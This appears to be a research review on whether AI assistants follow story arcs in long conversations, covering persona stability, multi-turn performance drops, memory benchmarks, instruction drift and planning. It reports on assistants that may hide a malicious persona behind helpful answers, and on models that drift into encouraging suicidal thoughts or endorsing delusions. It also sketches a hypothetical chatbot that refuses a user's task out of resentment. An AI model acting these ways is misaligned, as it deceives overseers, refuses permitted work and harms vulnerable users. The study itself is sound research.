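According to this account, each training example affects what sort of character the model takes the Assistant to be. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest this happens because someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious. The same training doesn't have this effect when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

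Characters in fiction can apparently affect the Assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on generated stories in which Alex helps John with a draft, but starts talking about bees whenever John tells Alex not to do something. It concluded that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. This is still a claim about character, since Alex's habit depends on what John has just said rather than how far the story has progressed.

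Marks and colleagues briefly discuss plot when they consider what their account might leave out. A model might simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character. They compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad* and imagine an assistant that is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. The Assistant wouldn't have planned or wanted the change, so studying its personality would not reveal the danger. They call this possibility "narrative agency" and don't claim to have shown that it happens.

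One of their experiments could be read this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A similar preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model gave the two results roughly equal chances.

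The coin belongs to the user, so the Assistant isn't simply choosing what to say. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. But they also offer explanations that don't involve plot, such as the Assistant's preferences influencing everything the model writes.

### Does training fix the assistant's character?

The main rival view is that post-training gives a model one stable character, which does not change with the plot of a conversation. Alexander wrote in 2023 that a model trained this way "only ever simulates one character". *LLMs roleplay characters* similarly interprets persona selection as teaching a model that a single persona produces all of its text.

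Marks and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant, and one helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given all the assistant's replies. Reusing a persona the model can already simulate is a simple way to fit such data. They also cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to the Assistant, but also found that emotional conversations could move a model away from it.

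Nardo doubts that post-training can remove a pretender, because someone pretending to be helpful gives the same answers as someone who is. Nardo suggests that post-training could make things worse. A commenter replied that the same argument applies to a character who behaves well for a while and then rants about toaster ovens. Training strengthens one character over another only if their replies differ during training, so there is no obvious reason why it would favour the pretender.

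To be stable, a character also has to be fairly complete. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers originally specified very little about the assistant and left models to fill in the rest. *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that the major companies other than Anthropic make almost no effort to give the assistant a consistent personality. If so, the rival view could be true of some companies' models but not others.

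### Three versions of the story-arc account

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to help with the printed programme for a village play. The conversation has 60 messages in total, and the chatbot writes the last one.

- In turn 5, Marta promises to thank the chatbot by name in the programme.
- Over turns 6 to 50, she makes it rewrite the plot summary nine times and blames it for her own mistake about a date. She also deletes a paragraph it had said it was pleased with. Its replies become shorter and cooler.
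- Turns 51 to 58 are a pleasant exchange about fonts and page numbers.
- In turn 59, she pastes in the acknowledgements, which thank everyone except the chatbot, and asks it to check the spelling.

In the recent-cues version of the story-arc account, the model uses the last few turns to identify the kind of text and continues in the same way. Turns 51 to 58 were friendly, so the chatbot cheerfully corrects the spelling in turn 60. If those turns had been a quarrel, the chatbot would have kept quarrelling, and the model would not have needed information about how the quarrel began.

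In the running-record version, the model also keeps track of the characters and any unresolved tension between them, much as a reader's situation model does. The record would include Marta's promise and the chatbot's growing resentment. In turn 60 the chatbot corrects the spelling, then coolly observes that a name is missing. For this, the model needs a record of the current state of their relationship, but not the order in which everything happened. Nardo's argument requires little more, since the model only has to retain the fact that the assistant has shown itself to be hostile.

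In the whole-arc version, the model represents the full course of the conversation and moves towards a fitting ending. Here the arc runs from a promise through loyal service and repeated slights to a false calm and a betrayal. At the climax, turn 60, the chatbot refuses to check the list and reminds Marta of her promise and the nine rewrites. This version requires the model to understand the conversation as a whole, and the *Breaking Bad* comparison fits it best.

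The whole-arc version can't predict anything so specific without first defining which ending is fitting. A mistreated helper might take revenge, leave or forgive Marta, and the model might produce a different ending each time someone regenerated the reply. The story might not even be about mistreatment. *The Bleeding Mind* suggests that training on successful conversations teaches a model to expect a smooth story in which the assistant completes the task. The fitting ending would then be a finished programme and a cheerful goodbye. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, a study of conversations with chatbots, argues that the chatbots use familiar story templates to affirm users and keep them engaged, which would also make a confrontation unlikely.

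The model would also have to infer that the conversation was ending from hints, such as the programme being nearly finished. Someone reading a novel can see how many pages are left, but the model has no such indication that Marta will stop after turn 60.

The rival view predicts that the chatbot will be as courteous in turn 60 as it was in turn 2, though a stable character can still react to how people treat it. Marks and colleagues warn that the model might portray the Assistant as resentful if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it. A complaint in turn 60 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a story arc had influenced the reply. The two accounts' predictions differ more clearly when someone edits the conversation and regenerates the last reply.

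| Account | Turns 1 to 50 removed | Same slights, but the worst come first | Marta adds in turn 59 that three more programmes are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent cues | Still cheerful | Still cheerful | Still cheerful |
| Running record | No complaint | Little change | Same complaint or a sharper one |
| Whole arc | No confrontation | Confrontation less likely | Confrontation probably delayed |
| Stable character | Still courteous | Still courteous | Still courteous |

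The extra programmes give the chatbot another reason for resentment, but they also suggest that more of the story is still to come. The running-record and whole-arc versions therefore predict changes in opposite directions.

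## What changes in a model's behaviour as a conversation grows long?

If the chatbot behaves oddly in turn 60 of Marta's conversation, it may have lost track of something she said earlier, or its manner may have changed even though it can still recall everything she said. Researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of change separately, with different tests.

Models do worse when information arrives over several messages than when it all arrives in one. Much of the drop in scores appears by the second message, and scores often level off after that. Changes in tone depend heavily on the model and the subject. In the longest conversations studied, these changes appear early instead of building up.

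### Splitting one request over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took requests that models could handle in one message and revealed them a piece at a time. In one maths problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details in later messages.

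GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the details ran out, so a model could have several tries. To check whether the rewording itself affected the results, each model also received all the details as a list in one message.

Fifteen models attempted 600 requests of six types, with ten runs of each version. The results for GPT-4.1 are fairly typical.

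| Task (GPT-4.1, 2025) | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Splitting a request over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% across all the models, relative to the original request. Putting the same pieces in one message lowered them by only 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

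The models lost consistency more than ability. For each request, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. Splitting the request lowered the 90th percentile by 16% on average, but more than doubled the gap between the two. The 90th percentile overstates ability on tasks with only right and wrong answers, where two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect 90th-percentile score. Still, the results show that the models could often solve a split request, though not reliably.

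This can happen even in short conversations. Laban and colleagues split 31 of the requests into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, and adding more made little further difference. Performance did not clearly drop when models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a model can translate new sentences without revising the old ones.

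#### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Other tests from 2026 show a similar early drop. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 by the second follow-up, then stayed roughly level. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. But the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder. *ToolTurns* also reports that its automatic judge wasn't given some of the earlier evidence, which could have affected the follow-up scores. Laban's experiment is more informative because the task stays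 the same.

The drop may also be a habit that training can change. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request split across messages as they would to the complete one, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. That result would be hard to explain if models had a fixed limit on combining messages, at least for requests this short.

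### Remembering earlier sessions

Conversation-memory tests use much longer histories, with questions about facts in them. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether a model can find information, combine it across sessions, reason about dates, notice when a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Each of its 500 questions comes with a history of about 100,000 tokens. LoCoMo (2024) has nearly 2,000 questions about ten conversations. According to *MemRouter* (2026), these conversations average 588 turns over about 35 sessions, but only 16,600 tokens.

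In March 2026, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, gave two models the complete histories.

| Model (tested in 2026) | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 48.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B did far worse on the test with longer histories, but the questions also differ, so length may not be the only reason. GPT-5-mini also judged all the answers, including its own. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) reports a lower LoCoMo score of 79.8% for Gemini 3 Flash on 600 selected questions.

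These scores are much higher than the 32% that GPT-4 Turbo scored on LoCoMo in 2024, when people scored 88%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). But the results are hard to compare, because LoCoMo's official scoring measures word overlap, with the weaknesses that ROUGE-L had on NarrativeQA, while the 2026 figures come from language-model judges. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) also cites an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong, so GPT-5-mini may have little room left to improve.

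*MemOps* (2026) better isolates the effect of the surrounding conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 91.6% of questions correctly when the relevant evidence was next to the question and 79.0% when it had to use the long conversation. That is a meaningful drop, but the model evidently still retained much of what people said.

Combining information from several sessions seems to be much harder than recalling information from one. *MemLens* (2026) tests memory of conversations that include images and reports the two abilities separately.

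| Model (2026 test) | Finding information, 32,000 tokens | Finding information, 128,000 tokens | Reasoning across sessions, 32,000 tokens | Reasoning across sessions, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 55.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.3% | 2.8% |

Making the conversation four times longer lowered GPT-5.4's score by between six and ten points, while the gap between scores on finding information and on reasoning across sessions was about 40 points at either length. Some of the difficulty may come from the images, since the same models do much better on text.

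Performance also depends on whether the model receives the full conversation. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested a memory system that reduced each LongMemEval history to about 2,900 tokens of separate facts. GPT-5-mini scored 49% with these facts and 82% with the whole history. A chatbot that replaces old messages with notes could therefore lose information that its model could have used.

### Fading instructions

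*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of changes in manner. The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, or sixteen messages. Each copy had its own instruction in its system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful.

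To test the French speaker after a given round, the researchers took a copy of the conversation and replaced the partner's message with a set question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then estimated how likely the reply was to be in French. Because they used a copy, the question didn't affect later rounds.

Across 200 conversations with randomly paired instructions, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. It had never seen the partner's instruction, so it could only have picked it up from the partner's messages.

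Llama 2 followed its instruction less closely over eight rounds, but it is now a very old model, so this is little evidence of how quickly a current model would forget an instruction. Forgetting an instruction to speak French is also a narrower change than becoming a different character.

### Which subjects move a model away from its usual persona?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of persona in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Marks and colleagues cite this research as evidence both for and against a stable character.

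The researchers recorded each model's activity as it answered questions normally, and again as it played up to 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Activity at a given layer of the network is a list of numbers, so they could average it and subtract:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's activity resembles its normal activity as the Assistant. Roles such as consultant and analyst are near the Assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard are near the other end.

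Each model then had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant end throughout. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, whichever of three language models played the user.

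The shift can affect what a model says. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within the usual range made its replies less harmful, which suggests the shift contributed to the behaviour.

#### Does the latest message explain the shift?

Lu and colleagues predicted a reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

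That would fit the recent-cues version of the story-arc account, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A message about grief probably comes from a therapy-like conversation, so it could predict the model's position even if the previous ten messages had caused the shift. A better test would put the same message at the end of different conversations.

### The same question after different conversations

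In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions, most of them programming, in which people had used AI coding tools. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user messages. The researchers copied sessions at different points and added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is.

In a new conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might just name Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. For comparison, the models also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length.

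Ding and colleagues compared 23 models using one session with 1,242 user messages. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Among models tested at all 12 points in the session, the average difference ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a rise of 0.15. The six models that did not score at least 0.30 points lower are perhaps the best evidence from 2026 that a model's tone can change little over a long session.

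The drop was present at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily afterwards. But the filler, which matched the length of the real text, was only about 30,000 characters long. This suggests each model received only a small part of the session at a time, so the later tests may not have used much more text than the early ones.

The change was also fairly mild, since naming a favourite language is much less serious than turning hostile. For nearly every model, the effect was smaller on the full set of 25 questions than on the five about coding. The ratings are somewhat subjective, as different judge models agreed only moderately. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

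*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off, in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations. This could happen if, for example, each exchange pushed a model one unit away from its usual behaviour, and the model then recovered a quarter of the distance it had drifted before that exchange. Its drift would never exceed four units, because at that point the push and the recovery would cancel out. Reminding a model of its goal reduced the drift in these experiments.

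### Two models left talking

Conversations between two copies of a model can end much more strangely. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in over 90% of conversations two copies of the model went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols with very few words.

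A regular sequence of stages looks more like a story arc than anything else described so far. But Ko and Geiping also cite an explanation by Scott Alexander that works without either copy predicting where the conversation is going. Each copy might simply reply a little more warmly than the other just did. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the twentieth reply would be 1.1²⁰, or nearly seven, times as effusive as the opening message.

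Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as social policies. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies at first resembled other models' replies but then moved towards a style typical of that model. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

To measure how distinct these end points are, the researchers converted each final reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's end points by the spread of its own. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, all above 1, which they take as evidence that the models' end points are distinct.

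But every model had to score above 1. If *W*(A) and *W*(B) are the spreads of two models' end points and *D* is the distance between their centres, the score works out as

(*W*(A) + *W*(B) + *D*²) / *W*(A)

This score is 2 for two models with the same spread and the same centre, so it doesn't show that the end points are separate. Ko and Geiping's plots are better evidence, because most models' end points form different clusters in them.

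When two different models debated, one often influenced the other more. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to draw its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the debate, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. If these conversations were heading towards a fitting ending for a debate, we might expect different models to end up in similar places. Different models could prefer different endings, but a simpler explanation is that each has its own style and picks up some of its partner's.

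### Explanations that need no story

At least four other processes could change a model's behaviour over a conversation. They can operate together, and the experiments rarely separate them completely.

#### Early instructions lose influence

As a conversation grows, a model has more text to attend to and may give less weight to its instructions. Li and colleagues measured this in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next reply. If attention had been spread evenly, the share would have fallen steadily with every new token.

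The researchers present this as a hypothesis about why instructions fade. A method that increased attention to the system prompt helped the model follow it, which supports the hypothesis somewhat. But the hypothesis can't explain most of the change in *ContextEcho*, because the filler text would have diluted the instructions as much as the real session did.

Models can make more use of the oldest text than of text from the middle of a conversation. In Laban's experiment, models writing summaries in the eighth turn cited documents from the first turn more often than those from the middle turns. Documents from the eighth turn received 20% of the citations, while those from turns 2 and 3 received only 8% each.

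#### Early guesses survive

A model told only that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight may assume a number of snowballs and calculate an answer. When the user later gives the real number, the model has to identify and discard that assumption.

On coding and maths tasks, models scored an average of 31 when they made their first attempt in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that guessing early caused the failures, since some kinds of problem may lead models to guess early. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt, as if the models were adding to old solutions instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete request.

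Repeating all the details at the end helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59% when the user split the request across messages, 77% when the user then restated everything in a final message, and 91% when the same list came first. The final message contained everything the model needed, so forgetting can't explain the remaining 14-point gap. Something earlier in the conversation must have interfered, most likely the model's own wrong answers.

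#### The model imitates its earlier replies

A model can copy the style of its earlier replies as well as their mistakes. In Marta's conversation, the chatbot's replies became shorter and cooler over many turns. The model might write another cool reply because many of the earlier ones were cool, without any record of why they became that way.

This could turn a small, accidental change into a lasting one. It would also help explain why one short exchange in the usual manner restored the models' tone in *ContextEcho*, since it gave them a fresh example to copy. Ding and colleagues' control tests suggest that the wording of the reminder mattered less than the interruption.

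#### The model agrees with the user

Models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Ko and Geiping cite work showing that the resulting loss of accuracy builds up over several turns. If a model accepts a doubtful claim in turn 5, the user may rely on that claim in turn 7, and the model's earlier agreement then gives it another reason to agree.

Sycophancy could contribute to the shift in therapy-like conversations, where a model may adopt a distressed user's view of their situation. It is a weaker explanation for Llama 2's adoption of its partner's instruction, because nobody asked the model to agree with anything. The model seems more likely to have simply imitated its partner's messages.

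#### Does the order of events matter?

These explanations depend more on what the conversation contains than on whether its events form a plot, so shuffling the conversation is a useful test. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the text of their coding sessions, it changed the models' tone about as much as the original order did. Text from an unrelated session had about as large an effect.

The change in tone therefore didn't depend on the particular course of events. The whole-arc version of the story-arc account predicts that it would in a session that has an arc. But a coding session may contain very little story, since people fixing software don't usually make promises to the chatbot or betray it. The same experiment on conversations like Marta's would be a much stronger test.

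## Do the limits in reading novels count against story-arc accounts?

A model that has trouble connecting the chapters of a novel may also have trouble following the arc of a long conversation. If so, that counts against the whole-arc version of the story-arc account. It counts only a little against the running-record version, which requires a model to know the current situation but not how it came about, and not at all against the recent-cues version, which requires only the last few turns.

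Reading tests are weak evidence even against the whole-arc version, partly because models have improved and partly because the tests measure something slightly different. Better reasons to doubt that version are that a conversation can build to a climax without the model tracking its arc, and that studies of models' internal activity have found few signs of planning more than a short way ahead.

### The argument in steps

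1. According to the whole-arc version, a model represents the full course of a conversation and moves towards an ending that fits it.
2. Models represent whole stories poorly.
3. The whole-arc version is therefore doubtful.

No published study appears to make this argument. It is an inference from the reading tests, and so are the objections and replies below, except where they cite a study.

The first step doesn't specify how much of the story a model has to represent. To confront Marta in turn 60, the chatbot needs her promise, some memory of the rewrites and the missing name, but not what they decided about fonts. Deng and colleagues found that models' answers about novels included most of the main themes but few of the details. An arc is closer to a theme than to a detail, so a model could misjudge many of NoCha's claims and still represent the overall shape of the book.

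But an arc also depends on connections, and the models of 2024 often failed to make them. One didn't connect the key that Nusis studies with the key that Din had found. A chatbot with the same weakness might remember Marta's promise and correct the spelling in her list of acknowledgements without connecting the list to the promise.

The second step is out of date. It fairly described the models of 2024, but scores on novels have risen a lot since then, and the strongest models of late 2026 have not been tested on new novels.

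### Can a model follow an arc it can't describe?

Answering a question about a text is different from being influenced by it. A person can leave a film feeling uneasy and be unable to say which scene caused it. Similarly, any text in a model's context window can affect its next reply, even if the model would get a question about that text wrong.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) tested whether early remarks directly affect a model's later responses. In each conversation, the user stated a value at least three turns before the model needed it. For example, a user might mention a price range and later ask for a booking. The researchers then stopped the model from attending to the words that gave the value. Across eight models, accuracy at selecting the right value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

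The influence can also be less specific. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 sometimes gave different answers to the same question depending on the earlier conversation. This tended to happen more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic.

Poor scores on reading tests therefore can't rule out that turn 5 influences turn 60. But the whole-arc version needs more than this kind of influence. A quarrel in turn 20 might make every later reply slightly cooler, whatever else happened. For the ending to fit the arc, the effect of each event has to depend on the others. For example, the nine rewrites have to matter more because Marta had promised to thank the chatbot. Tests of global comprehension measure something close to this ability to combine events, so the objection helps the running-record version more than the whole-arc version.

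### Shorter texts, half of them the model's own

Most conversations are much shorter than novels. A conversation of sixty 300-token turns has 18,000 tokens, about a seventh of the average book in NoCha. Errors caused by the amount of surrounding text should be less common at that length, though models have also made mistakes about stories of only a few pages.

The model also wrote half of the conversation, but this may not give it an author's advantage over a reader. Robert Jackson Bennett didn't have to work out what was in Aristan's vial, but an author has this advantage only after settling on a plot. A chatbot may not have settled on one, just as it hasn't settled on an object in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. Each reply starts from the text so far, so a plan that left no trace in the text can't carry over to the next turn unless the service also keeps the model's hidden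 reasoning.

Models don't seem to benefit much from seeing their own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations with chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages with less of the history. When one-sentence summaries replaced the chatbot's earlier replies, the answers were often as good as with the full history, or better. Keeping only the last exchange was often enough too. About 36% of the later messages made sense without any history.

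A model's old replies can also make its later ones worse. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses one method and later asks for a different method. With its old reply in context, the model copies a setting from the first method into the new code, which introduces a bug. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos, and deleting their earlier replies raised each model's average accuracy, by up to 12 points.

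These studies measured how well models answered questions, while the story-arc account is more about how well a reply continues the story. A reply that brought up old grievances when Marta asked for a spelling check would continue the story better, even though it would be a worse answer to her request.

### Do better readers follow arcs more closely?

If the whole-arc version is right, arc-like behaviour should become more common as models get better at understanding long texts. A decline or no change would count against that version.

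For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, then had older and newer models reply to the same messages. GPT-4 Turbo's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, 32% of the time. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 16% for GPT-5.4. Reading ability improved over this period, while the behaviour first rose and then fell.

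This is weak evidence against the whole-arc version, because OpenAI had good reason to train its newer models not to reinforce delusions. A fairer test would use an arc that no developer wants to suppress, such as a running joke that ought to reach its punchline at the end. It could also compare models that had the same behavioural training but differ in how well they read.

### How can an arc arise without a plan?

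Suppose we could measure the tension in a conversation as a number, and that in each turn it rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. The average change is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per turn, so over 50 turns the tension rises by 10 on average.

About 90% of such conversations would end more tense than they began. If the chatbot refused to continue as soon as the tension had risen by 10, the refusal would come after 50 turns on average. Anyone reading the transcripts would see a slow build towards a climax, even though each turn's tension depends only on the previous turn's tension and chance. A model could judge the previous turn's tension from the tone of the latest messages, so the recent-cues version would be enough.

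In Marta's conversation, this process would most likely lead the chatbot to correct the spelling cheerfully at turn 59, because turns 51 to 58 are friendly and the tension would be low by then. The whole-arc version predicts a confrontation. A confrontation after eight friendly turns would therefore be much better evidence that earlier events mattered than a quarrel that had grown steadily.

#### Escalation in real conversations

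*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that short-lived influences could account for escalation in real conversations. The researchers analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time.

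The strengths in the table are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

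A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect was mostly gone after a turn or two. The chatbot's own messages had the largest effect overall because they were frequent and their influence faded slowly. An influence that halves every 2.5 turns keeps about 76% of its strength from one turn to the next, so if the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the combined influence would add up to about 1 / (1 − 0.76), or four times that of a single reply. Once this total was high, it tended to stay high for as many as 17 of the chatbot's messages.

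The statistical model doesn't represent plot, and it counts each message the same whatever role the message plays in the story. But Mehta and colleagues did not compare it with a model that tracks an arc, which might fit the data as well or better. They also note that their data can't establish causes, since they didn't change what the chatbots wrote. The 19 people had relatively severe delusions and are unlikely to be typical users.

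### How consistent are the stories that models write?

A model that can't keep a story consistent while writing it is unlikely to guide a conversation through a story arc. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each and had another language model, o4-mini, check them for contradictions. Character errors include a character forgetting something they know or losing a skill.

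| Model (2025) | Average length in words | Errors per 10,000 words | Character errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.036 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 | 0.133 |

GPT-5's stories averaged about 12,000 tokens, two thirds the length of Marta's conversation, and the checker found one error for every 11 stories. The true rate is probably higher, because the checker caught 55% of the 1,000 errors that the researchers planted in other stories. Two professional novelists caught only 17% of the planted errors, so human readers might miss many of the errors in GPT-5's stories too.

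Errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story, so the rate per word stayed about the same. *ConWriter* (2026) also measured errors per word and found that some models had a lower rate in stories four times as long.

On average, geographical contradictions appeared 31% of the story's length away from the fact they contradicted, and contradictions of dates and times appeared 30% away. Two points chosen at random in a story are 33% apart on average, so these gaps don't suggest that models are especially likely to contradict distant facts, though Li and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models need better long-range memory.

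These results make the running-record version more plausible, since the best models of 2025 could keep track of facts and characters over roughly the length of a long conversation. They are less informative about the whole-arc version, because a story can be free of contradictions and still have no overall direction. The prompts also supplied at least some of the plot, including the ending in about a fifth of cases.

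Designers of systems for longer fiction often don't rely on the model to remember the plot. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) has a model write a full outline before the first chapter. The model then keeps a separate record of the characters, past events, and anything set up but not yet resolved.

A record helps only if the model can find the relevant entry. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) built a similar record for five serialised books of 50 chapters each and asked questions that required information from at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 36% correctly when given a general digest of the record, and 90% when a search program selected the relevant entries. In Marta's conversation, a chatbot could likewise have a record of her promise and still fail to use it when the acknowledgements arrived.

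### Do models plan ahead?

If a model is moving towards an ending, its internal activity might show signs of planning. The best-known evidence of such planning comes from rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about grabbing a carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model had a representation of "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers changed that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

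Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation both causes the model to write a particular word later and shapes the text in between so that the word fits. They tested five sizes of Qwen3 model on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. On couplets, the larger models often represented the rhyme in advance but didn't adapt the rest of the line to suit it.

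*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. At the start of the second line, the models' internal activity contained information about the coming rhyme, but they relied on the last word of the first line, rather than this information, to choose the rhyme.

A line of verse is about ten words long, but the arc of Marta's conversation covers thousands. How far ahead a model looks may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and found that they looked only a few tokens ahead in grammar-like text but further ahead when finding a path through a network.

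#### Looking ahead in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looked for planning in whole stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues gave four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a long story" 500 times each. GPT-6 Sol then divided each story into about 12 main events and labelled every event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

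The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the types of coming events from a model's internal activity at the end of the current event. For all four models, the classifiers did better than a constant guess up to at least four events ahead, or about a third of an average story. This could reflect planning, or it could reflect clues in the story so far. For example, two characters who have just quarrelled will probably either make up or part.

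Jung and colleagues therefore trained other classifiers on the text written so far. The classifiers trained on internal activity predicted the next event better than these did, but had no reliable advantage for later events. Most of the apparent lookahead could come from what the story so far makes likely, even if the model hasn't chosen a particular ending.

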